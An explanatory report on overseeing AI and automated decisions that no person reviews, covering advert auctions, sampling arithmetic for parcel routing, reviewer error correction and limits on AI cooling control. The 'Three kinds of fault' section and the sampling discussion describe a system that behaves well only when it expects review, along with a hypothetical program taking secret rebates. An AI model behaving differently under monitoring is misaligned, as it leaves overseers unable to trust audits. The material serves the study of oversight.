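# Overseeing AI decisions that no human directly sees

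## Decisions no one sees and the ways of checking them

Software now makes many *unseen decisions*, meaning decisions that no person looks at before or as they take effect. Such software routes parcels, charges and discharges batteries on the power grid, steers network traffic around broken links and picks which adverts readers see. Since nobody can look at each decision, the people responsible have to find faults in other ways. They can store records, check samples, set alarms, limit what the software may do, test it from outside, or have people or other AI systems review part of its output.

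Several of the cases below, including network outages, involve ordinary automation rather than AI. Engineers wrote the rules, and nothing in the system learned from data. These cases belong here because they pose the same oversight problem, with thousands of actions that nobody watches, and because the public record of what went wrong is often better. However, a simple rule-based program gives the same answer to the same input, whereas AI output typically varies, as Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST. An engineer who replays the inputs to an AI system may therefore not see the fault again.

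### One advert auction, from request to effect

While a news page loads on someone's phone, the publisher's site asks for an advert to fill an empty slot. An advertising exchange, which auctions such slots one at a time, sends possible buyers a *bid request*, a message describing the slot and the person about to see it. *What is real time bidding*, by the US privacy group EPIC, lists device identifiers, location and browsing history among the data in these requests. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2019), described requests that included the health condition a person had been reading about.

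In the procedure described in Google's *Real-time Bidding*, each buyer's software then reads the request, applies its own bidding logic and returns a price and an advert. It can send an empty bid if the buyer has no use for the slot. The highest bidder's advert appears on the page. The bidding logic may be a machine-learned estimate of what this reader is worth to a shoe company, or a few rules that a marketer typed in; the auction runs the same way with either. Buyers usually quote prices per thousand adverts, so a shoe company that wins at two dollars per thousand spends a fifth of a cent, and no one there knows that this purchase took place.

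Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* gives a typical deadline of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds for a bidder's response, including the time messages spend travelling. Google wants 85 percent of a bidder's responses to arrive within the deadline and throttles bidders that cannot consistently meet this target.

People could not approve each bid. Suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds to read a request and judge the price. The ICO wrote of billions of adverts a day, and checking a single bid for each of just one billion would take about 2.8 million hours, or nearly 350,000 people working eight-hour days without a break. Even with that many reviewers, the checks would come too late, because ten seconds is ten times the longest typical deadline and 125 times the shortest. At 20 dollars an hour, each check would also cost more than five cents, while the purchase itself is worth a fifth of a cent.

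The bidder is thus a small example of what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls full autonomy, in which the system makes a decision and puts it into effect without human approval.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can still have a role in such a system, and it is useful to distinguish roles by what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate a person who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. With a gate, no decision comes out until the person acts. With a switch, the system carries on unless the person stops or changes it. The difference can be small in practice. A program that waits for a click before it acts has a gate, while one that allows thirty seconds for a veto and then goes ahead has a switch.

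Approving each decision is the strongest position on paper, since it can stop the very first bad one. It fails where decisions come too fast, as in the auction, and it also fails where the approver clicks by habit. Baum and Laux argue that a person who rubber-stamps every output provides no oversight at all, even though nothing can happen without that person. (Attention tends to slip when faults are rare, a problem with a section of its own below.)

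Watching and intervening takes less labour, because the person acts only when something looks wrong. A supervisor with a dashboard can halt a fleet of warehouse robots before a collision. But the person must be able to act before the harm occurs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before any driver could correct it. A marketing manager watching an advert campaign is far too slow to stop any single bid, but can pause the campaign after ten bad minutes and save the rest of the day's budget. Whether this counts as live oversight depends on whether "the decision" means one bid or the day's campaign, so it helps to specify which is meant.

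Reviewing AI decisions afterwards can change only future ones. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read stored conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor read a bad explanation, the student had already read it. The conversations had no names attached, so tutors could not tell from the reviewing screen which student to correct. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the feedback before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, and their doubt seems reasonable.

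The positions differ in whether the check comes before or after a decision takes effect, not in how long the delay is. If a company holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after a check, the checker can still stop any of them, but a review even one minute after a decision has taken effect is too late to stop it.

Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective as a way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. That is right for a single irreversible act, such as a large payment to a fraudster. It looks too strong for small decisions that repeat millions of times, because a reviewer who finds the fault on the second day can prevent it from affecting people on the third.

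People can also set limits before the system runs, such as a maximum bid or a daily budget. These limits work however fast the system makes decisions, but they only guard against harms that somebody anticipated. A program can stay under every cap and still waste money steadily.

### The vocabulary of checking

Any check made after a decision depends on a *log*, a stored record of what a system received, decided and did. Chartboost's *Open RTB 2.6 Bid Response Specifications*, one exchange's rules for bidders, require an identifier and a price for each bid and provide for notices of a win or a loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask for a fuller record, with an auditable chain from the source data through the decision and the action to its effect.

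*Log-level data* means records of each single event, rather than totals or averages. In advertising, these records can include the time of each advert and the address of the page it ran on, according to *When Will Brands Demand Transparency?*, a post by the law firm Reed Smith. A monthly report of two million adverts at two dollars per thousand looks healthy even if 100,000 of them ran on pages that no human visited. Someone with a row for each advert, including its page address, could notice the problem.

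Even a complete log does not provide *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of the right decision or the real outcome. Chartboost warns in its rules that a win notice is "not necessarily indicative of a delivered, viewed, or billable ad". Someone needs evidence from the phone to learn whether the advert appeared, and the shoe company may have to wait weeks for a sale to learn whether the bid was worth making. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. This is probably the hardest problem in overseeing these decisions.

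A *sampling audit* checks some decisions, chosen at random or by risk, to judge all of them. The tutors did roughly this, with 40 or more reviews a week. Late in the study they got a filter for picking out particular conversations. Choosing by risk in this way can find more problems per hour of reading, but the share of bad conversations in the sample then no longer estimates the overall share. A random sample does give that estimate, though it can miss a rare fault completely, for arithmetic reasons covered in the next section.

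*Anomaly detection* automatically compares current behaviour with expected behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. If an advertising campaign normally spends 100 dollars an hour, its owner might set the alarm at 200. If a cup final doubles the audience and sets off the alarm when nothing is wrong, that is a *false alarm*, which is a warning about a decision or system that was in order.

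The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that a check or reviewer finds. Nobody knows how many real faults a live system has, so engineers can measure the rate by inserting known faults, called *planted faults*. If they plant 50 and the check finds 40, the rate is 80 percent, at least for faults that resemble the planted ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. An overseer who requires less evidence catches more faults but also stops more sound decisions. When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings. For example, if 100 of a million decisions are faulty, a check that finds 90 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound decisions produces 90 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones.

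Someone then has to sort these warnings through *escalation*, which means passing a flagged case to a more careful reviewer, usually a person. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient and also reports the pattern to colleagues who can limit or suspend the tool. Reporting the pattern may fix many later decisions as well.

### Three kinds of fault

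A *sudden failure* is a fault that changes a system's behaviour abruptly. For example, a bad update makes the bidding program send empty bids to every request, and spending falls to zero within minutes. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's behaviour or surroundings that makes its decisions worse, with no deliberate cause. A model trained on last year's shoppers, for instance, overpays a little more each week as tastes change. *Subtle misbehaviour* is harmful or unauthorised conduct in which each action looks normal. A buying program might, whenever two slots are about equally good, choose the one from a seller who pays the program's operator a secret rebate. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many of these near-ties and finds, for example, that one seller won 900 out of a thousand.

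Rao and colleagues also put steady service, drift and deceptive behaviour in separate categories of monitoring. Their report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how often each fault occurs.

A check that works well against one kind of problem can be nearly useless against another. An alarm on hourly spending will catch the empty bids. But if the overpayment grows by 1 percent a week, an alarm that compares each week with the one before and goes off at a 10 percent rise will never go off, and after a year the company will be paying 68 percent too much. A random sample with good ground truth would show that drift, perhaps within a month or two, but a monthly sample is no help when the whole system goes down one morning. Neither method helps much with the rebate if the reviewer looks at purchases one at a time, because no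 single purchase has anything wrong with it.

Unlike drift, subtle misbehaviour in an AI system may depend on whether anyone is watching. Rao and colleagues report concern about systems that behave differently when monitored. A system that can tell which of its actions will be reviewed might behave well only in those, and the sample would then be weak evidence about the rest. A high detection rate on planted outages therefore does not show that review would catch a program that takes rebates.

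### Four questions for each case

Four questions make systems as different as a battery and a chatbot easier to compare: what records existed, who could check them against ground truth, what revealed the fault, and how long did that take?

Often only part of the record is available. A log may include the decision but omit the input that explains it, or the pieces may be stored on different machines. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of this kind of scattered logging.

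The company that holds the log of a decision and the person who knows its real outcome are often different, which affects who can check it. In online advertising, for example, the exchange logs which bid won, and the advertiser finds out whether anyone bought the product. Even advertisers, who pay for the ads, can lack full access to the logs. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported on a study of 39 advertisers, of whom only 21 had full log-level data.

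An alarm, an audit, a customer's complaint or luck may have revealed the fault. Asking which one did is useful even where the operator had extensive checks, because something other than those checks may have found it.

The time to discovery is measured from when the fault began, not from when somebody first became suspicious. Repair takes further time, and one NIST workshop participant found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. Any collection of real cases contains only faults that somebody eventually found, so typical delays are likely to be longer than those in the known cases. Planted faults avoid this bias because whoever inserts one knows when it began and whether anyone found it.

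## What a random sample can reveal: parcel routing as a worked example

A fictional parcel company uses software that makes 10 million routing decisions a day, each sending one parcel to its next depot. One decision in 10,000 is faulty, so about 1,000 parcels a day go to the wrong place or take a needlessly long route. The arithmetic is the same whether the software is a learned model or a set of hand-written rules. A real company would not know its fault rate, but assuming one here lets us calculate how often a reviewer who reads a sample of decisions would notice a fault.

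If a share p of all decisions is faulty, one decision picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such decisions are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a sample of n contains at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one route in 10,000 is faulty, a random sample of 500 has a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^500) of including at least one fault. A team that reads 500 routes a day would see no fault on about 19 days out of 20. The team would have to read about 30,000 routes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The table gives the chance for some other fault rates, and the reading time at two minutes a case.

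| Faulty share (faulty decisions a day) | 500 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (1,000) | 4.9% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 (10,000) | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 6 in 1,000 (60,000) | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Reading time | 17 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

The chance depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the percentage of decisions checked. The same 500 checks at a regional firm with 100,000 decisions a day and the same fault rate would also have a 4.9 percent chance. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while the share that people review falls from 10 percent to 5. Weekly checks therefore rise from 100 to 250, and the insurer learns more about its error rate. The article treats the change as a loss of oversight,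 which is right in the sense that the number of decisions nobody reviews rises from 900 to 4,750.

Finding a fault is also much easier than measuring the fault rate. If the parcel team reads 30,000 routes and finds three faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number of faulty decisions a day runs from about 200 to 2,900.

### What a clean sample allows

Suppose the team reads 500 routes and finds nothing wrong. Some surgeons were in a similar position in the 1990s, when they reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula, now usually called the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the fault rate p that would produce a clean sample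 only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives roughly −np = −3, so p is about 3/n.

If the team finds no faults in 500 checks, the limit is 0.6 percent, or 60,000 faulty decisions a day, which is 60 times the true number. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 checks without a fault. The true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so a sample of that size would be free of faults only one time in 20.

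The limit is a cautious upper bound rather than a forecast, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95 percent bounds in later calculations may backfire. A parcel company that hired enough people to rescue 60,000 parcels a day would have 60 times as many staff as it needed. The paper recommends combining the clean sample with other knowledge, which here might include customer complaints. It also warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting results. After 500 clean checks, two textbook choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give estimates of about 20,000 and 10,000 faulty decisions a day.

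Sometimes the company only needs to decide whether today's routing was good enough. Manufacturers have long used *acceptance sampling* for this kind of decision. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Its main purpose is to judge whether a batch is acceptable, not to estimate its quality. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the simplest plans, in which an inspector draws n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. The designer picks n and c to balance the risk of rejecting a good batch against the risk of accepting a bad one.

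The parcel company could treat each day as a batch, check 30,000 routes and start an investigation if more than six are faulty. An ordinary day, with three faults expected in the sample, would pass about 97 percent of the time, while a day with four times the usual faults would pass only about 5 percent of the time. With 500 checks, no cutoff would distinguish the two kinds of day nearly as well.

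The burden of proof then matters a good deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis (the claim that stands until evidence refutes it) to a legal presumption. Five hundred clean checks would not refute a claimed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 or one of 1 in 200. A regulator who presumes the system is sound would therefore keep that presumption, and so would a regulator who presumes it is faulty.

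### Reviewers who make mistakes

The example so far has assumed that reviewers recognise every fault. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which covers every other way a check can mislead. Overlooking a bad route is a nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not make a reviewer better at spotting faults.

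If reviewers find only half the faults, the effective fault rate in the formula is halved too. Thirty thousand checks then have a 78 percent chance of turning up a fault, and a 95 percent chance requires 60,000. After 500 checks with nothing found, the upper limit doubles to 1.2 percent, or 120,000 decisions a day. A detection rate of one half may sound pessimistic, but careful readers do miss things. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently read 80 test conversations with their company's AI ordering assistant. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. (Attention usually gets worse when faults are rarer still, as a later section explains.)

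Reviewers also flag sound decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a sample of 30,000 produces about 300 false alarms. The sample contains three real faults, and the reviewers catch one or two of them, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. Reading the sample takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working an eight-hour day, and re-examining the flags at ten minutes each adds another 50 hours. The 60,000 checks needed with these reviewers would occupy 250 people for a day.

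There is a standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which came out of medical screening. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of cases that reviewers flag. Flags come from faulty decisions at rate d and from sound ones at rate f, so r = d × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for the true fault rate gives:

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction when one AI system grades another. The paper estimates the grader's two error rates from human-labelled cases. The correction works well when faults are common. If 5 percent of routes were faulty, reviewers with d = 0.5 and f = 0.01 would flag 3.45 percent of all routes, and the formula would correct that to 5 percent.

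The method fails when only 1 in 10,000 routes is faulty. The reviewers flag on average 301.5 routes out of 30,000, only 1.5 more than if every route were sound, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 17. If they flag 320, the corrected estimate is 13,600 faulty decisions a day. If they flag 290, it is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero, which is sensible but tells the reader very little. The assumed false-alarm rate must also be almost exactly right. If the company assumes 1 percent and the true rate is 1.1 percent, the estimate will be too high by more than 20,000 faults a day. Even with both error rates known perfectly, the company would have to review about 16 million routes to distinguish a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero, which is more than the 10 million decisions it makes in a day.

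*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a separate weakness of the correction, which becomes unstable when d − f is small, that is, when the reviewer flags bad cases only slightly more often than good ones.

For rare faults, it is better to recheck every flagged route against ground truth, such as depot scans that show where the parcel went. This removes the false alarms, and the company can then divide the number of confirmed faults by the detection rate. One or two confirmed faults in 30,000 still give only a rough estimate, but a small error in the false-alarm rate f can no longer greatly distort it.

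### Looking where faults are likelier

Suppose past faults show that 1 percent of decisions, perhaps those for newly built addresses, contain 80 percent of the faults. This group has 800 faults among 100,000 decisions a day, or 1 in 125. About 375 random checks within it give a 95 percent chance of finding a fault and take 12.5 hours, compared with 1,000 hours when sampling from all decisions. But the other 200 faults are spread among 9.9 million decisions, so the same chance of finding one of them requires about 150,000 checks, or 5,000 hours.

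An auditor can also discover the risky group while checking. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, built a program that uses each labelled case to learn where errors are likely and to choose the next case. They tested it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human labels was 88 percent overall but varied from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories, and the program learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew the weak group could finish in as few as 15 to 25 checks. So few checks were enough because errors in the weak groups were common, and an auditor should not expect such small numbers when the error rate is 1 in 10,000.

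Zhou and colleagues also found that weak auditing strategies often passed systems that had a weak group. Someone could easily mistake passing one of these audits for proof that a system was sound.

The main reason to keep some purely random checks is that the parcel company's idea of a risky route comes from faults it has already found. If an update starts to misroute rural parcels, a team that checks only parcels going to new addresses will never see one, and its results will look as good as before. Random checks also give every decision a chance of being reviewed, which matters if a system might behave better on decisions it expects someone to check.

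Random checks outside the risky group also let the company estimate the total number of faults, provided it weights each fault by how rarely it checks the group the fault came from. If the team reads 375 of the 100,000 risky decisions, each one stands for about 267, so three faults suggest 800 in that group. If it also checks 125 of all the other decisions, a single fault there stands for about 79,000. Chance can therefore change the estimated total by tens of thousands, so the company should report the two groups separately.

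Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn this mixture into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. An error found by a random check raises the threshold sharply, so the expert sees more cases, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time the share of errors that escape review settles near a chosen target, say 10 percent, even if the confidence scores are poor. (Poor scores just mean more reviewing.)

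The guarantee depends on the random checks, and its margin of error grows as either checks or errors become rarer, which is a problem for the parcel company. In the two safety tests that Gibbs and colleagues ran, 21 and 30 percent of the AI's outputs were errors, thousands of times the parcel rate. They offer a version for rare errors that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions, but the company would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 without any checks. They also assume that the expert is always right.

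### Clustered faults and daily samples

Faults often come in clusters. Suppose the company has 1,000 depots with 10,000 decisions each, and all 1,000 faults occur at one depot. A random sample of 500 decisions from the whole day still has a 4.9 percent chance of including a fault, because the formula depends only on how many faults there are. But if the reviewers save effort by picking one depot and reading 500 of its routes, their chance falls to about 0.1 percent, since they will almost always pick a depot with no faults.

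The uncertainty calculation must account for such groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a classifier to compare 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of 82 scientific papers. It calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper tend to resemble each other. Likewise, a parcel analyst would redraw whole depots. The same applies when an auditor samples users, as with Meta's housing adverts in a later section.

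Once somebody finds the first fault, clustering makes others easier to find. One in ten routes at the bad depot is faulty, so checking 29 more routes there gives a 95 percent chance of finding another.

A company that does not sample every day is more likely to miss faults that cluster in time. If 10,000 faults occur on one day in ten and none on the others, 500 checks a day give a 39 percent chance of finding a fault over the ten days. Doing all 5,000 checks on one randomly chosen day lowers that chance to 10 percent, because nine of the ten days have no faults to find.

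Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, we can calculate part of the answer, because daily samples add up. At 500 checks a day, the parcel team finds its first fault after 20 days on average, and needs 60 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. By day 60, 60,000 parcels have gone astray. If reviewers miss half the faults, both waiting times double.

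Repeated checks make a needless alarm more likely. Suppose the company tolerates 1 fault in 10,000 and raises an alarm on any day when a sample of 500 contains one. If the fault rate stays at the tolerated level, the chance of at least one needless alarm is about 5 percent on a given day but 78 percent over 30 days. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. Applied to the parcels, an auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the fault rate has risen to 1 in 1,000. Each fault multiplies the stake by ten, and each sound route shrinks it by 0.09 percent. If the rate is still 1 in 10,000, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the auditor looks or when the auditor stops. Two faults in roughly the first 1,790 checks are enough to bring the stake to 20 dollars. If the rate has risen to 1 in 1,000,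 an auditor who checks 500 routes a day will reach 20 dollars within four days slightly more than half the time.

### Having a machine check everything

For faults that a program can define exactly, such as a parcel sent to a depot that does not serve its postcode, using a second program to check all 10 million routes is better than reading a sample of 500. Financial auditors do something similar when they use software to test every item in a set of transactions, which the PCAOB allows.

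But someone has to measure the checking program's own detection rate and false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. If it missed half the faults, 500 would remain among the routes it passed, and people would need to check about 60,000 of those routes at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Measuring the detection rate with planted faults takes much less work, although a program that finds 40 out of 50 may have a true detection rate between about 67 and 89 percent. People still need random checks of passed routes to learn about faults that nobody thought to plant.

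Human labels are still needed no matter how many cases an AI grader judges. Lee and colleagues show that once the grader has judged a practically unlimited number of cases, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set used to measure the grader. In one of their examples, the grader correctly recognises 90 percent of good answers and 70 percent of bad ones, and narrowing the confidence interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled cases.

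Zhang and colleagues found a more basic failure in their ordering assistant. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations, but a human analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The correction formula cannot help, because it cannot give a fault rate above zero when r is zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. None of these counted as a failure, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The evidence comes from one company's product and from deliberately difficult conversations, so the figures may not apply to other systems. Still, a parcel company whose checker reports no faults would have good reason to have a person check some of the passed routes every day.

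## Data-centre cooling: limits on what the AI may do

Checking a sample of decisions reveals faults only after the software has made them. Operators of physical equipment can also rule out some decisions in advance, as Google does with the machine-learned system that cools its data centres. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) carry away. The best way to run these machines changes with the weather and the load, so adjusting them often can save energy.

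### From advice to control

At first the AI only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a live test the system cut cooling energy by 40 percent and PUE overhead by 15 percent. Overhead is the part of PUE above 1, so a 15 percent cut would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17.

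Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, and they told the developers this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which changes the settings itself. In the terms used earlier, the operators went from being a gate to being a switch. The software acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, unless somebody stops it.

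### One five-minute cycle

At the start of each cycle, the data centre sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to the AI in Google's cloud. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks that choice against its own limits before changing anything.

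The second check protects against a corrupted message or an error in the cloud software. It would not help if an engineer had typed the same wrong limit into both systems.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the plant then runs on hand-written rules.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic of the confidence test for a closely related system. (Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own actions, here the energy used.) Ten networks each predict, say, the highest water temperature that would follow from a proposed setting. If μ is their average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the ten and u is the limit, the setting survives only if:

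μ + σ ≤ u

With a limit of 45°F, a setting with an average predicted temperature of 44.3°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.4, because the two add up to 44.7. It fails if the standard deviation is 1.0, because the total is then 45.3. In about 5 percent of cycles, the system tries a promising setting whose energy use is uncertain, to learn from the result. It chooses only from settings that passed the temperature test.

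Gamble and Gao report that savings at Google rose from 12 percent at the launch of direct control to around 30 percent nine months later. They had kept the AI within a narrower range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety. These savings are measured against the same sites' performance before AI control, so other changes, such as new equipment, could account for part of the gain.

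### Trials in two buildings

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a building-management company, to run a better-controlled comparison at a university's chiller plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's ordinary rules controlled the cooling on alternate days, so that weather and demand would be similar for both. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load.

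The AI used 9 percent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the larger figure for the mixed-use complex. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the AI might have saved more in an average building. But the trials avoided the extremes of the year, and the AI saved less on hot days with heavy demand, so it might save less over a full year in a hot climate.

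The fallback worked much as it did at Google. The AI was switched off automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could find no permitted action, and staff could also switch it off themselves. Only a person could switch it back on, which gave somebody a reason to ask what had gone wrong.

The team found several faults, and the limits revealed only some of them. The most instructive was in an early model whose predictions barely depended on the settings it was supposed to choose between. Its average prediction error looked fine because the old rules had hardly ever varied those settings, and the other readings explained nearly all the variation in the data. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with a few dozen relationships they already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low load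 should raise energy use.

Other faults were in the limits themselves. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings, and sometimes these conflicted so that no action could satisfy them all. The team noticed because the software produced nothing. In other cases the limits were too tight, which engineers discovered when they compared the AI's choices with those produced by the ordinary rules and found that the latter included actions the AI could not take. Automatic checks caught many broken sensors, but the team found others only by watching closely or after the AI had lost control.

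Luo and colleagues do not report how long discovery took. Their paper has 36 authors, and a typical building manager could not watch a chiller plant as closely as a team of that size could.

### What a limit guarantees

At one of the sites, the AI could set a chiller's water temperature anywhere from 40 to 52°F. A one-line comparison checks each of the day's 288 decisions, so if a faulty model outputs 60°F, the setting is blocked. A random sample of decisions could miss a rare fault, but a limit stops any fault of the kind it covers the first time it occurs.

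But this guarantee covers only the temperature setting, not the water's actual temperature. If a pump fails on a hot afternoon, the water can reach 55°F while the setting stays at 45°F. Luo and colleagues likewise say they can guarantee limits on actions, but that limits on temperatures and other readings hold only if the predictions are right. An operator who needs the water to stay in range therefore also needs a sensor and a fallback that can cope with the failure.

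The sensor may be wrong too. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the AI's improvements, which is right if the main sensor is accurate. But if that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F, even though the log shows it within the limit. Operators would need a third thermometer to tell which is the case.

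### Faults inside the limits

A controller can waste energy while keeping every setting and temperature within its permitted range. Data from the trials show that two chillers use more electricity than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, or 700 kilowatts of heat, yet the limits allowed up to three. A controller that needlessly ran a second chiller for ten hours every night, using an extra 30 kilowatts, would waste 300 kilowatt-hours a night and nearly 110,000 a year.

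Wear builds up in a similar way. To protect the chillers, Luo and colleagues did not let them turn on and off more than once every two hours. This limit is sensible, since a controller that acts every five minutes could otherwise start a chiller 144 times a day, but it still permits 12 starts a day. If the ordinary rules would have started a chiller twice a day, the AI could start it six times as often for years without breaking the limit.

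The objective can also be wrong. Suppose a data centre's servers use 1,000 kilowatts and everything else uses 100, for a PUE of 1.10. A controller that minimises PUE lets the rooms get warmer, within limits, and saves 10 kilowatts of cooling. The fans inside the servers speed up to compensate and use 20 kilowatts more. Because those fans count as computing equipment, PUE falls to about 1.09 (1,110 divided by 1,020) even though the site uses 10 kilowatts more. Nothing suggests that this happened at Google, but a controller trained on PUE alone would not be penalised for it.

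These faults show up in totals and comparisons, so someone has to count chiller starts over a month or read the meter for the whole site. Alternating the AI with the ordinary rules, as Luo and colleagues did, is a good way to find waste because it shows what the plant would have used without the AI. Once people know about a fault, they can often write a new limit against it, such as a monthly cap on starts, although they can get the limit wrong (the next section describes a case of faulty settings in grid batteries).

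### Cooling and other plant in 2025 and 2026

Google's 2018 account and the building trials are now old, and good public evidence about current systems is harder to find. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described Google's system in January as still operating and processing thousands of sensor measurements every minute. The article is weak evidence on technical details, though, because it misreported the 15 percent cut in PUE overhead as a 15 percent improvement in PUE itself, which would take a data centre from a PUE of 1.20 to an almost perfect 1.02.

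For commercial buildings, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still relied in March 2026 on the two trials with Trane, which it called field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have also tested learned control in a real building. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control and reinforcement learning–based* describes field tests that compare learned control with conventional control and with a published set of improved rules. The second comparison is useful because a building owner might get much of the saving from the improved rules without overseeing an AI.

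In other industrial plants, machine learning is more often used to predict and advise. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists typical uses such as spotting early signs of equipment trouble, predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) It also mentions small models inside local controllers that balance loads or keep a machine in a safe state. Companies typically use large language models in their business offices, on data exported from the plant.

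### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the duties for such systems. The system must record events automatically, and its logs must be kept for at least six months. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider must keep monitoring the system after release.

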